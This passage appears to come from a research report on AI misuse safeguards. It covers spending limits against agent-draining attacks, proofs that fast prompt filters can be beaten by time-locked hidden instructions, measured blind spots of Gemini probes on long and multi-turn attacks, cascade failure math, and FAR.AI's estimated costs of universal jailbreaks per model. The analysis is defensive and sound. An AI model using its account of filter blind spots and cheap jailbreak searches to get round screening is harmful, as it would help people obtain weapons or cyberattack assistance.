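The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against all three settings, and the limits stopped every one. The growth limit usually acted first. Without it, five of the six kinds of attack used between 4 and 15 times as much before another limit stopped them. The researchers then designed attacks that grew slowly enough to stay below the growth limit. The other limits stopped these at a cost of no more than 10.5 cents, slightly over the allowance because the software counts a call's cost only after the call finishes. In live tests, the limits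 stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and the provider's own limit on message size stopped the other two.

The growth limit interrupted only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs of short, ordinary work, but the limit of five steps in a row stopped all 60 harmless tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers changed this rule to account for how fast the input was growing, it stopped none of them, though the spending limit still stopped seven. In the 20-call example, growth of 5,000 tokens per call is acceptable, but the fifth prompt would contain 22,000 tokens, so the check would end the session there whether or not anyone was attacking it.

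A tight spending limit can make each completed task more expensive. In another test, agents attempted 24 tasks of ten stages each with a fixed limit of 10 cents per task. They completed 13, and the limit stopped nine others, each after nine stages. With a flexible limit that rose to 13 cents and then 16 cents as the software confirmed progress, the agents completed 22. The average session cost 9.9 cents with the fixed limit and 11.3 cents with the flexible one, but total spending per completed task was 18 cents with the fixed limit and 12 cents with the flexible one. The test doesn't show how much of this improvement came from checking progress, because the flexible limit also allowed more spending.

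An agent's owner can also reduce the cost of each call by shortening old tool results. In the main comparison, keeping them in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. When the results were deleted, agents on each of two AI services completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier information. With short summaries, they completed 10 on one service and 11 on the other. Ordinary software produced the summaries without another call to a model. Summaries remove most of an attacker's padding, but they don't stop a tool from prompting the agent to make another call.

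Such limits seem to be uncommon. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public projects that connect tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Only 17 contained any of the four kinds of limit, and only one limited spending. However, some owners may set limits elsewhere. The maintainers of the protocol's Python software replied that the application running the agent is responsible for controlling what goes back into the model.

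A limit on each session also doesn't cap the number of sessions. If each session costs 10 cents, an attacker who can start 10,000 a day on a public chatbot could still waste about $1,000 a day. The owner could add a daily limit based on normal usage, but Kelly and colleagues warned in 2021 that an attacker can increase traffic so gradually that an automatic limit rises with it.

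## Do cheap screening models have predictable blind spots?

A puzzle that wastes computing time passes a safety screen because it contains nothing harmful. A harmful request can also pass if the screening model fails to interpret it correctly. An operator can predict some of these misses because the screening model uses far less computation on each request than the model behind it.

### When the filter does less work than the model

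A small screening model can let a harmful request through if its meaning becomes clear only after a lot of reading or reasoning. The small model classifies the request by its surface features, while the large model may work out the harmful meaning and act on it.

A stronger filter narrows the gap but costs more. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that if a filter were as powerful as the model it guards, there would be little reason to use the untrusted model. The operator would also need a way to ensure that the filter itself was safe. Attackers therefore know that a useful filter is weaker than the model it guards.

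How much this matters depends on how hard the request is to understand. Recognising a request for help with a chemical weapon takes much less knowledge than giving that help, which is why Anthropic's tiny probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. Small models fall behind larger ones when the request itself is hard to understand. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), which appeared at USENIX Security 2026, showed that deployed systems have this weakness.

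### A proof that some filters must fail

Ball and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Their setting has three parts:

- An untrusted language model gives harmful answers to some prompts.
- A source of innocent prompts stands for ordinary users. These prompts have to be varied, since a filter could otherwise keep a list of them.
- A filter reads each prompt and accepts or rejects it. Its makers can query the model as much as they like while they train the filter, but in use the filter can't look inside the model and has to run much faster than it. It must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, because a filter that rejected everything would be safe but useless.

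The theorem states that for any such source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a second source of prompts that make that model produce harmful answers and that no fast filter can tell apart from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced these in 1996 as a way to send a message to the future. The sender can create a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a long calculation. Each step depends on the one before, so extra computers don't help. In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that looks like the random variation in ordinary prompts. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't and can't detect that there is one.

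Formally, if the model takes about t steps per token, then for some ε between 0 and 1, a filter limited to far fewer than t^ε steps can do little better than guess. The theorem doesn't give a value for ε. If ε were ½ and t were a trillion, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps. It doesn't cover a filter that does, for instance, a tenth of the model's work.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every model behaves this way. The model in the proof checks each prompt for a puzzle, solves any it finds and obeys the instruction inside. Ordinary training gives a model no reason to do this. Ball and colleagues accept that the behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody used them. Their example is a 2016 attack on programs on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more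 than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed theoretical.

The full proof is also limited because it relies on one kind of puzzle, which a quantum computer could break. Ball and colleagues leave open whether the proof would work with other kinds.

They also prove two versions without the speed limit, in which no practical filter can detect the harmful prompts, however much larger it is than the model. These versions require the model either to share a secret key with the attacker or to publish a key that the attacker can use. That could be true of a sabotaged model, but not of an honest provider's model under attack from a stranger.

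The theorem therefore means that nobody can design a fast outside filter and prove that it works for every possible model. An operator can't use the theorem to work out how often a real filter will fail.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried to measure this in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They put several filters around a range of current models and gave the filters growing budgets. The share of harmful outputs fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and every filter. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs counted as harmful may be harmless text that contains those words. A plateau over the budgets they tried also doesn't show that a better filter would level off at the same point.

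### What changes when the filter sees more

The theorem about prompt filters assumes that the filter receives only the prompt. An exchange classifier also receives the model's answer. If the model works out a hidden instruction and writes a harmful answer in plain words, the classifier can assess the answer without having to work out the instruction.

Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for filters that read both the prompt and the answer. It holds even for filters that run for longer than the model, but it needs a different assumption, that the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. In the proof, nobody can recognise the harm in time by reading the answer, and it emerges only when the answer affects the world. They accept that where harm is easy to recognise, output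 filters are easy to build.

Plain instructions for a known weapon are much closer to the easy case, so exchange classifiers are a good reply to the first theorem for the kind of misuse Anthropic's system covers. Nobody has proved that a small exchange classifier recognises every form such instructions can take, or that it always does so before the user has read the important part.

Unlike filters that work from outside the model, activation probes use the model's internal representation of the text. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) argue in *Safety Beyond the Interface* that this gives the defender information that an outside attacker can't see. Their probes had 12.6 million weights, about 0.16% as many as the Llama model whose activations they read. On two public collections of harmful content, the probes performed about as well as separate safety models with 7 or 8 billion weights. But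 the tests left out jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence of how well the probes work against attackers, who can still influence the activations through their choice of prompt without seeing them.

A probe may also miss some of what the model has understood, because the model may represent a meaning in a form that a simple weighted sum doesn't detect. The model may also work out what a difficult request means only while it reasons towards an answer, after a probe that reads only the prompt has already run. Anthropic's probe reduces this problem by continuing to read while the model writes. Google's published study tested only probes that read the prompt.

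### Google's tests of probes for Gemini

That study, by Kramár and colleagues, shows in the most detail where a cheap first stage fails. They built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, and tested them on nine sets of prompts about computer security and ordinary topics.

Four of the sets were harmless. They contained ordinary chat and coding prompts, security questions that resemble attacks, conversations about security that never turn malicious, and very long prompts full of code, with an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The other five were harmful:

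- short requests for help with an attack, which security experts had collected
- long prompts with such a request somewhere in a large amount of code
- conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns
- short requests combined with publicly known jailbreaks
- adaptive attacks, which another language model wrote for this test

For the adaptive attacks, another model compared Gemini's answers with those of a version without safety training. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful, so requests that became harmless when rewritten didn't inflate the results.

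The training data consisted of about 3,200 prompts, of which only 41 were multi-turn attacks. The researchers trained all but one of the probes only on short prompts. They trained the other on long prompts for comparison, which cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted into the chips' memory.

The table shows how often six classifiers missed each kind of attack and how often they flagged harmless prompts. The first four are probes, and the last two are language models instructed to classify the prompt.

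| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
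| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The worst failures came from long prompts, where averaging dilutes a harmful passage, as in Anthropic's 2025 tests. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 50-token passage contributes about 0.006% of the average. A weighted average gives more influence to tokens that look important, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens with a little weight each can still outweigh a few harmful ones.

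Kramár and colleagues fixed this by changing how the probe combines its scores. The probe in the fourth row takes a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. A harmful passage then counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. This cut the misses on long attacks from 88% to 3% without training on long prompts. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at a similar solution, which used the highest scores instead of an average.

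Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because they contain more passages that could cause one. If each run of ten tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger one 59% of the time. Some of the study's probes had this problem. One that used the highest single-token score flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, and another flagged 82%. Averaging scores over ten tokens before taking the highest kept the rate to 1.2%.

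The improved probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Flash did. A run of ten tokens is too short to combine evidence from different turns, so the probe depends on the model's activations for information from earlier turns. The 41 training examples may also have been too few.

The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, even though its training data contained none. It missed 42% of adaptive attacks, hardly better than the weighted average it replaced. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite other work suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

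Real attackers would probably do better than the test suggests, because they can try a request more than once, while the attacking model had only one attempt at each. In an earlier version of the test, it had ten attempts and learned after each one whether it had succeeded. This feedback didn't help, since ten fresh first attempts worked better.

The miss rates also depend on the threshold. When the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they later settled on, the improved probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 70% of adaptive attacks instead of 42%. An operator can set the threshold to flag more requests when the probe only escalates them. The probe that flagged 44% of long harmless prompts missed only 4% of adaptive attacks and 3% of multi-turn ones, but escalating nearly half of all million-token prompts would be very expensive.

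### A cascade that beat the large model

The improved probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that classifies prompts. When Kramár and colleagues combined it with Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash more requests than at the best setting made the results worse. The share of requests sent to Flash at that setting is uncertain, because the main text gives 8% and an appendix gives about 3%.

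A cascade can outperform its second stage used alone because the probe classifies the extreme cases by itself, and it caught some attacks that Flash missed, particularly known jailbreaks and long prompts.

"Fewer errors" here means a better combined score, which counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. The score can therefore improve even if the number of missed attacks doesn't fall. The researchers say that the cascade also missed fewer attacks than the language model, but the graph they cite for this shows only the combined score. The margins of error also overlap for most settings. The large cost saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

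### Why a miss at the first stage is final

Security engineers often put several checks in a row so that one can catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the checks fail independently and any of them can block an attack, the chance that an attack gets through is the product of their miss rates. For example, if two checks have miss rates of 10% and 5%, 0.5% of attacks would get past both.

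That formula doesn't apply to a cascade whose first stage can only clear or escalate. If the first stage clears a harmful request, the second never receives it, and if the first escalates it, the second can still clear it. An attack succeeds if either stage misses it. Let m1 and m2 be the shares of harmful requests that each stage would miss if it saw all of them, and let b be the share that both would miss. Then:

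missed by the cascade = m1 + m2 − b

If the errors are independent, b is m1 × m2. If they have a correlation ρ, it is:

b = m1 × m2 + ρ × √(m1 × (1 − m1) × m2 × (1 − m2))

The table uses miss rates of 10% and 5%. In the last row, the second stage misses only requests that the first would miss too, which is the highest correlation these two rates allow.

| Correlation between the errors | Missed if every request gets both checks | Missed by the cascade |
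|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Correlated errors weaken a system that runs both checks on every request, because the second check catches less of what the first missed. In a cascade, where the second stage checks only what the first flags, correlated errors reduce total misses. When both stages tend to miss the same requests, the second stage adds fewer misses of its own. But the cascade's miss rate can't fall below the first stage's, so if an attacker raises the first stage's rate to 60%, the cascade misses at least 60%.

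Operators accept this because a cascade refuses few harmless requests. With the false positive rates used earlier, 10% and 1%, it refuses one in a thousand of them. A system that blocks every request that either stage flags would refuse 10.9% of them if the errors were independent.

The upper threshold in Google's design helps with part of the problem, because the second stage can't mistakenly clear what the probe has already blocked.

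A first stage that keeps checking while the model writes, as Anthropic's does, has more chances to raise an alarm. But these chances are far from independent, because every check uses the same probe, with the same weaknesses.

### How often do safeguards fail together?

Shared errors were a problem in software before language models. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions of a program written by different people would fail independently, and found that they didn't. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions their result alongside more recent work on language models. In that work, when models from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than half the time, and models that shared more errors were worse at overseeing each other. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) concludes that a cascade can't repair errors that its models share.

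*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often different defences against jailbreaks fail together. Two probes that read different layers of the same model had the most correlated failures, at 0.646. That was only 0.026 above the level expected without a shared cause in how the probes work, so it isn't strong evidence that similar safeguards share weaknesses. Some harmful goals are probably easier to achieve than others, whatever the safeguard.

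A probe and a text classifier work differently, but they may still miss the same attacks, so an operator can't assume that their failures are independent. A high correlation between their failures doesn't prove that they share a flaw, either. Measuring the correlation requires running both on the same attacks, including those the first stage would normally clear.

### Certified classifiers in a cascade

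*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) identifies a further problem, in cascades of image classifiers that try to certify their answers. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a certain size to the image can alter the classifier's answer. A classifier can't always produce this proof, so researchers had built cascades that try one classifier after another and use the first certified answer. If no classifier can certify its answer, the cascade uses the last one's.

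Mangal and colleagues proved that a cascade's answer can be unsafe even if the classifier that gave it has a valid certificate. Suppose the first classifier can't certify its answer for an image, but the second certifies that the image shows a cat. For a slightly different image, the first classifier may be able to certify that it shows a dog, so the cascade stops there and answers "dog". Each certificate is correct about its own classifier, but neither covers a change in which classifier answers.

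They then attacked existing cascades to see whether this happened in practice. One cascade for handwritten digits was correct and issued a certificate on 96% of the test images, but under attack it remained correct on only 11%. The best single classifier in that cascade was correct, with a valid certificate, on 95.5% of the images, so the cascade was much less robust than one of its own parts. The attack did less damage on colour photographs, succeeding on between 3% and 18% of the images that the cascade had certified and classified correctly.

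Mangal and colleagues also designed a voting system that keeps its guarantee. Every classifier votes, and the system certifies the winner only if its certified votes outnumber the certified votes for any one rival plus all uncertified votes. This works because only the uncertified votes can change. But every classifier must run on every image, which removes the saving that makes a cascade attractive. The researchers also found it hard to improve on single classifiers with real images.

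The theorem doesn't apply directly to safety cascades, because their classifiers have no certificates and a change in wording is much harder to measure than a change in pixels. The theorem still gives operators a reason not to assume that a cascade is as robust as its separately tested stages, since an attacker can also change which stage makes the decision.

Some language model cascades used in data processing come with a guaranteed limit on how far their results can differ from the large model's. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* points out that this limit does not guarantee that the results are correct. A safety cascade with the same kind of guarantee could still miss everything that the large model misses.

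### Which gaps an operator can predict

Long prompts are the most predictable weakness, because the way a probe averages its scores makes it miss attacks in them. The operator can confirm this before launch by adding harmless text to known attacks, and a better design removes most of the problem. A separate small model isn't necessarily safer, since Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

Cheap screening models are also likely to have trouble detecting harm that builds up over a conversation, and newer designs address this. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model, Beam. The probe has only about 350,000 weights but keeps a memory that it updates with every token, so its score can reflect earlier turns. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages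 from long sessions with AI agents.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The probe had an advantage because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels. But the comparison shows that a cheap classifier with the right training can beat a much larger model without it.

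In Google's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks than the less capable Flash in all five harmful sets, which complicates the argument from unequal computation. Pro also flagged fewer harmless security questions, so it may have been more reluctant to call a prompt harmful. The amount of computation limits what a classifier can understand, but its training, instructions and threshold also affect what it misses.

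Requests unlike the training data are generally riskier, but how much riskier is hard to predict. The researchers fully tested two probes produced by AlphaEvolve. The probes missed almost the same share of short attacks, 9.3% and 9.7%, but one missed 42% of known jailbreaks and the other 11%. An operator who compared them only on short attacks would have had no reason to expect that difference.

Adaptive attacks are the least predictable, because the attacker reacts to whatever the operator has fixed. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that people had adapted to Beam. When they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But attackers in a replay can't respond to the new probe. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe against attackers who could. On one model, it caught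 every attack of two adaptive kinds but only 65% of those aimed at the probe itself. On a second model, a similar probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can find its blind spots by trial and error, without knowing in advance where they are. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) notes that if the classifier is public and always gives the same result for the same input, whatever gets past the copy will also get past the original. If the classifier is private, the attacker loses that certainty but can still send requests to the live service and see which ones it answers.

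## What does an attack cost compared with the defence?

An attacker who tests a private classifier by trial and error pays for each attempt until a method works. They can then reuse, sell or publish that method until the provider notices and blocks it. The provider has to pay to screen every request for as long as the service runs, because it can't tell in advance which ones are hostile.

### Cost per success and cost per use

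If an attacker needs fresh attempts for every harmful request, the relevant measure is the cost per success:

cost per success = average spending per attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs 5 cents and 2% of attempts succeed, each success costs $2.50 on average. A defence can raise this figure by making attempts more expensive or less likely to succeed. For example, *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before answering. The average success rate across seven kinds of attack fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. If each attempt still cost the same, a success would cost about five times as much.

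Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes success rates for single attempts on new models. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 on average to succeed on Astra and 18 on Neon. At 5 cents per attempt, that would cost about $3.57 on Astra and 88 cents on Neon. But these rates are averages, and some requests may fail every time, however much an attacker spends on them.

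A universal jailbreak changes the sum because the attacker pays for the search only once. Let S be the cost of the search, m the number of uses before the provider blocks the method, and q the price of each use. Then:

cost per use = S/m + q

If the method works on only three quarters of requests, each useful answer costs a third more than this.

The count m includes everyone who uses the method, so publishing it spreads the search cost over many people. Later users pay only q. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on its successor.

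### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

The best public estimates of S also come from FAR.AI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared the safeguards of four companies' flagship models. The team used 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

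The researchers tested the combinations on harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. There were 72 requests per field. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they used three rounds and dropped the failures after each:

| Round | Requests per field | Share that had to succeed |
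|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A combination that passed the last round in at least one field counted as a universal jailbreak for that model.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Cost per universal jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
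| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Gemini, 46% of the expert red-teamer's combinations worked, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. Someone with that experience would therefore need about two tries, while a random search would need about 56. The dollar figures exclude the cost of gaining or hiring that experience, and they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

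The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Automated judges decided whether each answer gave real help. When people checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. At that rate, a method that works on 90% of requests would appear to work on 69% and fail the last round. The judges wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. But they didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some of the attacks counted as successes may have produced instructions that don't work.

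These results are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. A newer model isn't always harder to break. The random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, although the ones that the expert had found in biology no longer worked on Grok 4.5.

### Two ways to estimate the dollars

The figures of $58 and $278 are averages, calculated as total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 on the one against Gemini. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would stop earlier, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what such an attacker would spend.

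This imaginary attacker works much like a screening cascade. Each candidate method gets a quick test on 8 requests, and only those that succeed on at least half go on to a full test on 103. The full test is long enough to tell a method that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one. If a share s of candidates passes the quick test, the average number of requests per candidate is:

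8 + s × (103 − 8)

With s at 10%, this comes to 17.5 requests instead of 103. The researchers multiply it by the price per request and by the number of candidates the attacker goes through before one succeeds. They then add a correction for near-duplicates. For an attacker who runs the full test on everything, the costs are much higher:

| Field | Grok 4.5, quick test first | Grok 4.5, full test only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, quick test first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test only |
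|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |

A cheap first stage therefore saves the attacker a factor of 5 to 11, for the same reason that it saves the provider money.

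The two estimates can differ on where a model is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives a simple average of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok, the lowest of any field. In the table above, however, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the Grok fields where the search found anything. The table's estimate gives less weight to methods that barely passed and to groups of similar methods.

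The correction for similar methods is debatable. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one idea amount to a single weakness and are harder to find than ten unrelated methods. But someone who draws candidates at random is equally likely to hit either group. Similarity matters more after a method is found, because one fix may stop all ten variations.

In all of these estimates, Grok costs less to attack than Gemini, and both cost far less than the other two models, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price. The launch announcement overstates what $58 buys. It describes an attack that worked in every field, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and the random search mostly produced methods that each worked in only one field.

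### What the $14,000 bound means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it couldn't divide spending by successes. It used a statistical rule instead. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working one only about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. Timm and colleagues converted a limit of this kind into a cost of $14,200. If a working combination exists, they are 95% confident that finding it by this kind of search would cost at least that much. The figure is best read as an average, since a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

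The bound depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of a particular model. FAR.AI gives the same bound, $14,200, for all 12 combinations of model and field in which it found nothing, including biology on Grok, the weakest model overall. If it had searched twice as much and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled with the same safeguards.

The bound also covers only the kinds of attack in the test. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but cost too much to run across the whole test. A skilled attacker would not have to search at random, and so might succeed for less than $14,000.

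### What early blocking is worth

The formula for cost per use shows how much the provider gains by blocking a method quickly. The table assumes that each use costs 5 cents and that, for the two stronger models, the search cost equals the $14,000 bound.

| Model | One use before blocking | 100 uses | 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58.05 | $0.63 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278.05 | $2.83 | $0.08 |
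| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $14,000.05 | $140.05 | $1.45 |

A provider that blocks the Grok jailbreak after one use instead of 100 makes each use about 92 times as expensive. Slow blocking can also cancel out strong safeguards. A $14,000 method that works for 10,000 uses costs less per use than a $278 method that the provider blocks after 100.

As long as q is small, halving m has the same effect as doubling S. Blocking a known method sooner may be much easier than building a classifier that takes twice as much work to beat. But the provider controls only how quickly it responds, not how often the attacker uses the method in the meantime. If blocking takes two days, an attacker who sends 10 requests an hour gets 480 uses, and a script could send thousands. An attacker who needs only one answer, such as working malware, may get it before the method is blocked.

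The calculation also depends on every new search costing as much as the last. If a fix blocks only one exact wording, close variants still work, and the attacker can switch to one at almost no cost. FAR.AI's random search would have given an attacker 63 methods for Grok, though many probably exploited the same weakness. Fixing that weakness could block many of them at once and make the next search more expensive.

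Broader fixes also flag more legitimate requests. According to the security company F5, Anthropic responded to one reported method with a classifier that blocked it in more than 99% of tests but also flagged some legitimate coding requests. If a classifier stops 99% of uses at random, the attacker needs about 100 attempts per success, which raises the running cost of each success from 5 cents to $5.

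### Counting effort in hours, queries and computation

Token prices don't include the attacker's time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours and one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every model was eventually jailbroken. At an assumed $50 an hour for skilled work, 10 minutes costs about $8 and 7 hours costs $350, so labour can cost more than the tokens. Hours are hard to compare between studies, though, because an expert may finish in minutes what takes a beginner days.

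Automation replaces some of that labour, but the reported price of an automated attack can leave out most of the investment. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated search succeeded against two leading companies' classifiers for a few hundred dollars each. That price excludes months of development and the accounts that an ordinary attacker would lose to bans.

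The effort of an attack can be measured in computation, which doesn't depend on wages or list prices. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow this measure from cryptography, where a system's "work factor" is the amount of computation needed to break it. They add up the operations performed by the target model, the judge and any model helping the attacker. They then record the average computation per request at which half of the requests have succeeded, with at most ten queries for each request.

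These are their results for an open model with 7 billion weights:

| What the attack needs | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success | Success within ten queries |
|---|---|---|
| A set of fixed templates | 23 | 94% |
| A second model to revise the request | 39 | 97% |
| Full access to the target's weights | 400 | 73% |

The attack that used the most computation succeeded least often, so an attacker with a limited budget would have no reason to choose it here. A test that included only this attack would greatly overstate the computation needed to break the model.

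More safety training doesn't always increase the computation an attack needs. In one family of models with 8 billion weights, the template attack needed 9 trillion operations on the untrained version, 52 trillion after the first stage of training, and 26 trillion after two further stages. Within a single model, the computation needed also varied by up to about five times between types of harm, which an overall average would hide.

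However, a model that takes more computation to break doesn't necessarily have stronger safeguards. With the attack that requires the weights, a model with 7 billion weights took 20 times as much computation to break as one with half a billion. The larger model has 14 times as many weights, so most of the increase probably came from its size.

The most demanding attack took between 3 and 10 hours on one chip to work through 200 requests. If the chip rents for $1 an hour, that is at most 5 cents per request. The attacked models were small open models without separate classifiers in front of them, so these prices don't carry over to a commercial service.

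Outsiders don't know how much computation a query to a closed model takes, so *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target model instead. Every outside attacker has to make these calls, and each one may bring the attacker closer to a rate limit or a ban.

In one comparison of 11 attacks, the ranking depended on how many calls were allowed. Against one small open model, an attack that used a second model to plan its attempts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while one that tried random variations succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, the random attack succeeded on 96% and the planned attack on 91.5%. A defence chosen from a five-call test could therefore target the less effective attack if real attackers can make 100 calls.

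Counting only calls to the target can also understate the attacker's work. One attack in the study needed an average of 3.9 calls to the target, but it called the attacker's own model many times to prepare them. The provider never receives those preparatory calls, so they create no risk of a ban. An attacker with a single valuable account would accept the extra computation to protect it, while one with hundreds of disposable accounts would probably use less computation and send the target more queries.

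### The defender's yearly bill

A service that answers 10 million requests a day at 2.8 cents each, the cost in the earlier Fable 5.2 example, would spend about $102 million a year on answers. Screening would cost about $1.02 million more at the 1% overhead Anthropic estimates for Claude Opus 4, or about $24 million more at the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers. All of these figures use list prices.

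Besides computing, the company pays for wrong refusals. If the system refuses 0.05% of requests, as Anthropic's did in its trial on live traffic, it turns away about 1.8 million requests a year, most of which would be harmless. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each wrong refusal loses the company 50 cents of business, refusals would cost nearly as much as the screening itself. The company also has to pay the people who build and update the classifiers. Timm and colleagues think that the strongest safeguards in their tests resulted from more than a year of repeated improvement.

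Dividing the $1.02 million by Grok's $58 suggests that the defender spends about 17,600 times as much as the attacker. But the two figures belong to different companies. For Claude Fable 5, with a search cost of at least $14,000, the ratio is at most 73. It also changes with traffic, even if neither the safeguards nor the attacks change:

| Requests per day | Screening cost per year | Screening cost divided by $58 |
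|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | 176 |
| 10 million | $1.02 million | 17,600 |
| 1 billion | $102 million | 1.76 million |

A larger service looks worse by this measure only because it has more customers, who also bring in more revenue. In every row, screening costs 1% as much as answering.

Finding a jailbreak for Grok, however, costs about 207,000 times as much as screening one request, which costs 0.028 cents. This comparison is no more informative, because the provider has to screen every request, while the attacker doesn't have to repeat the search for each one.

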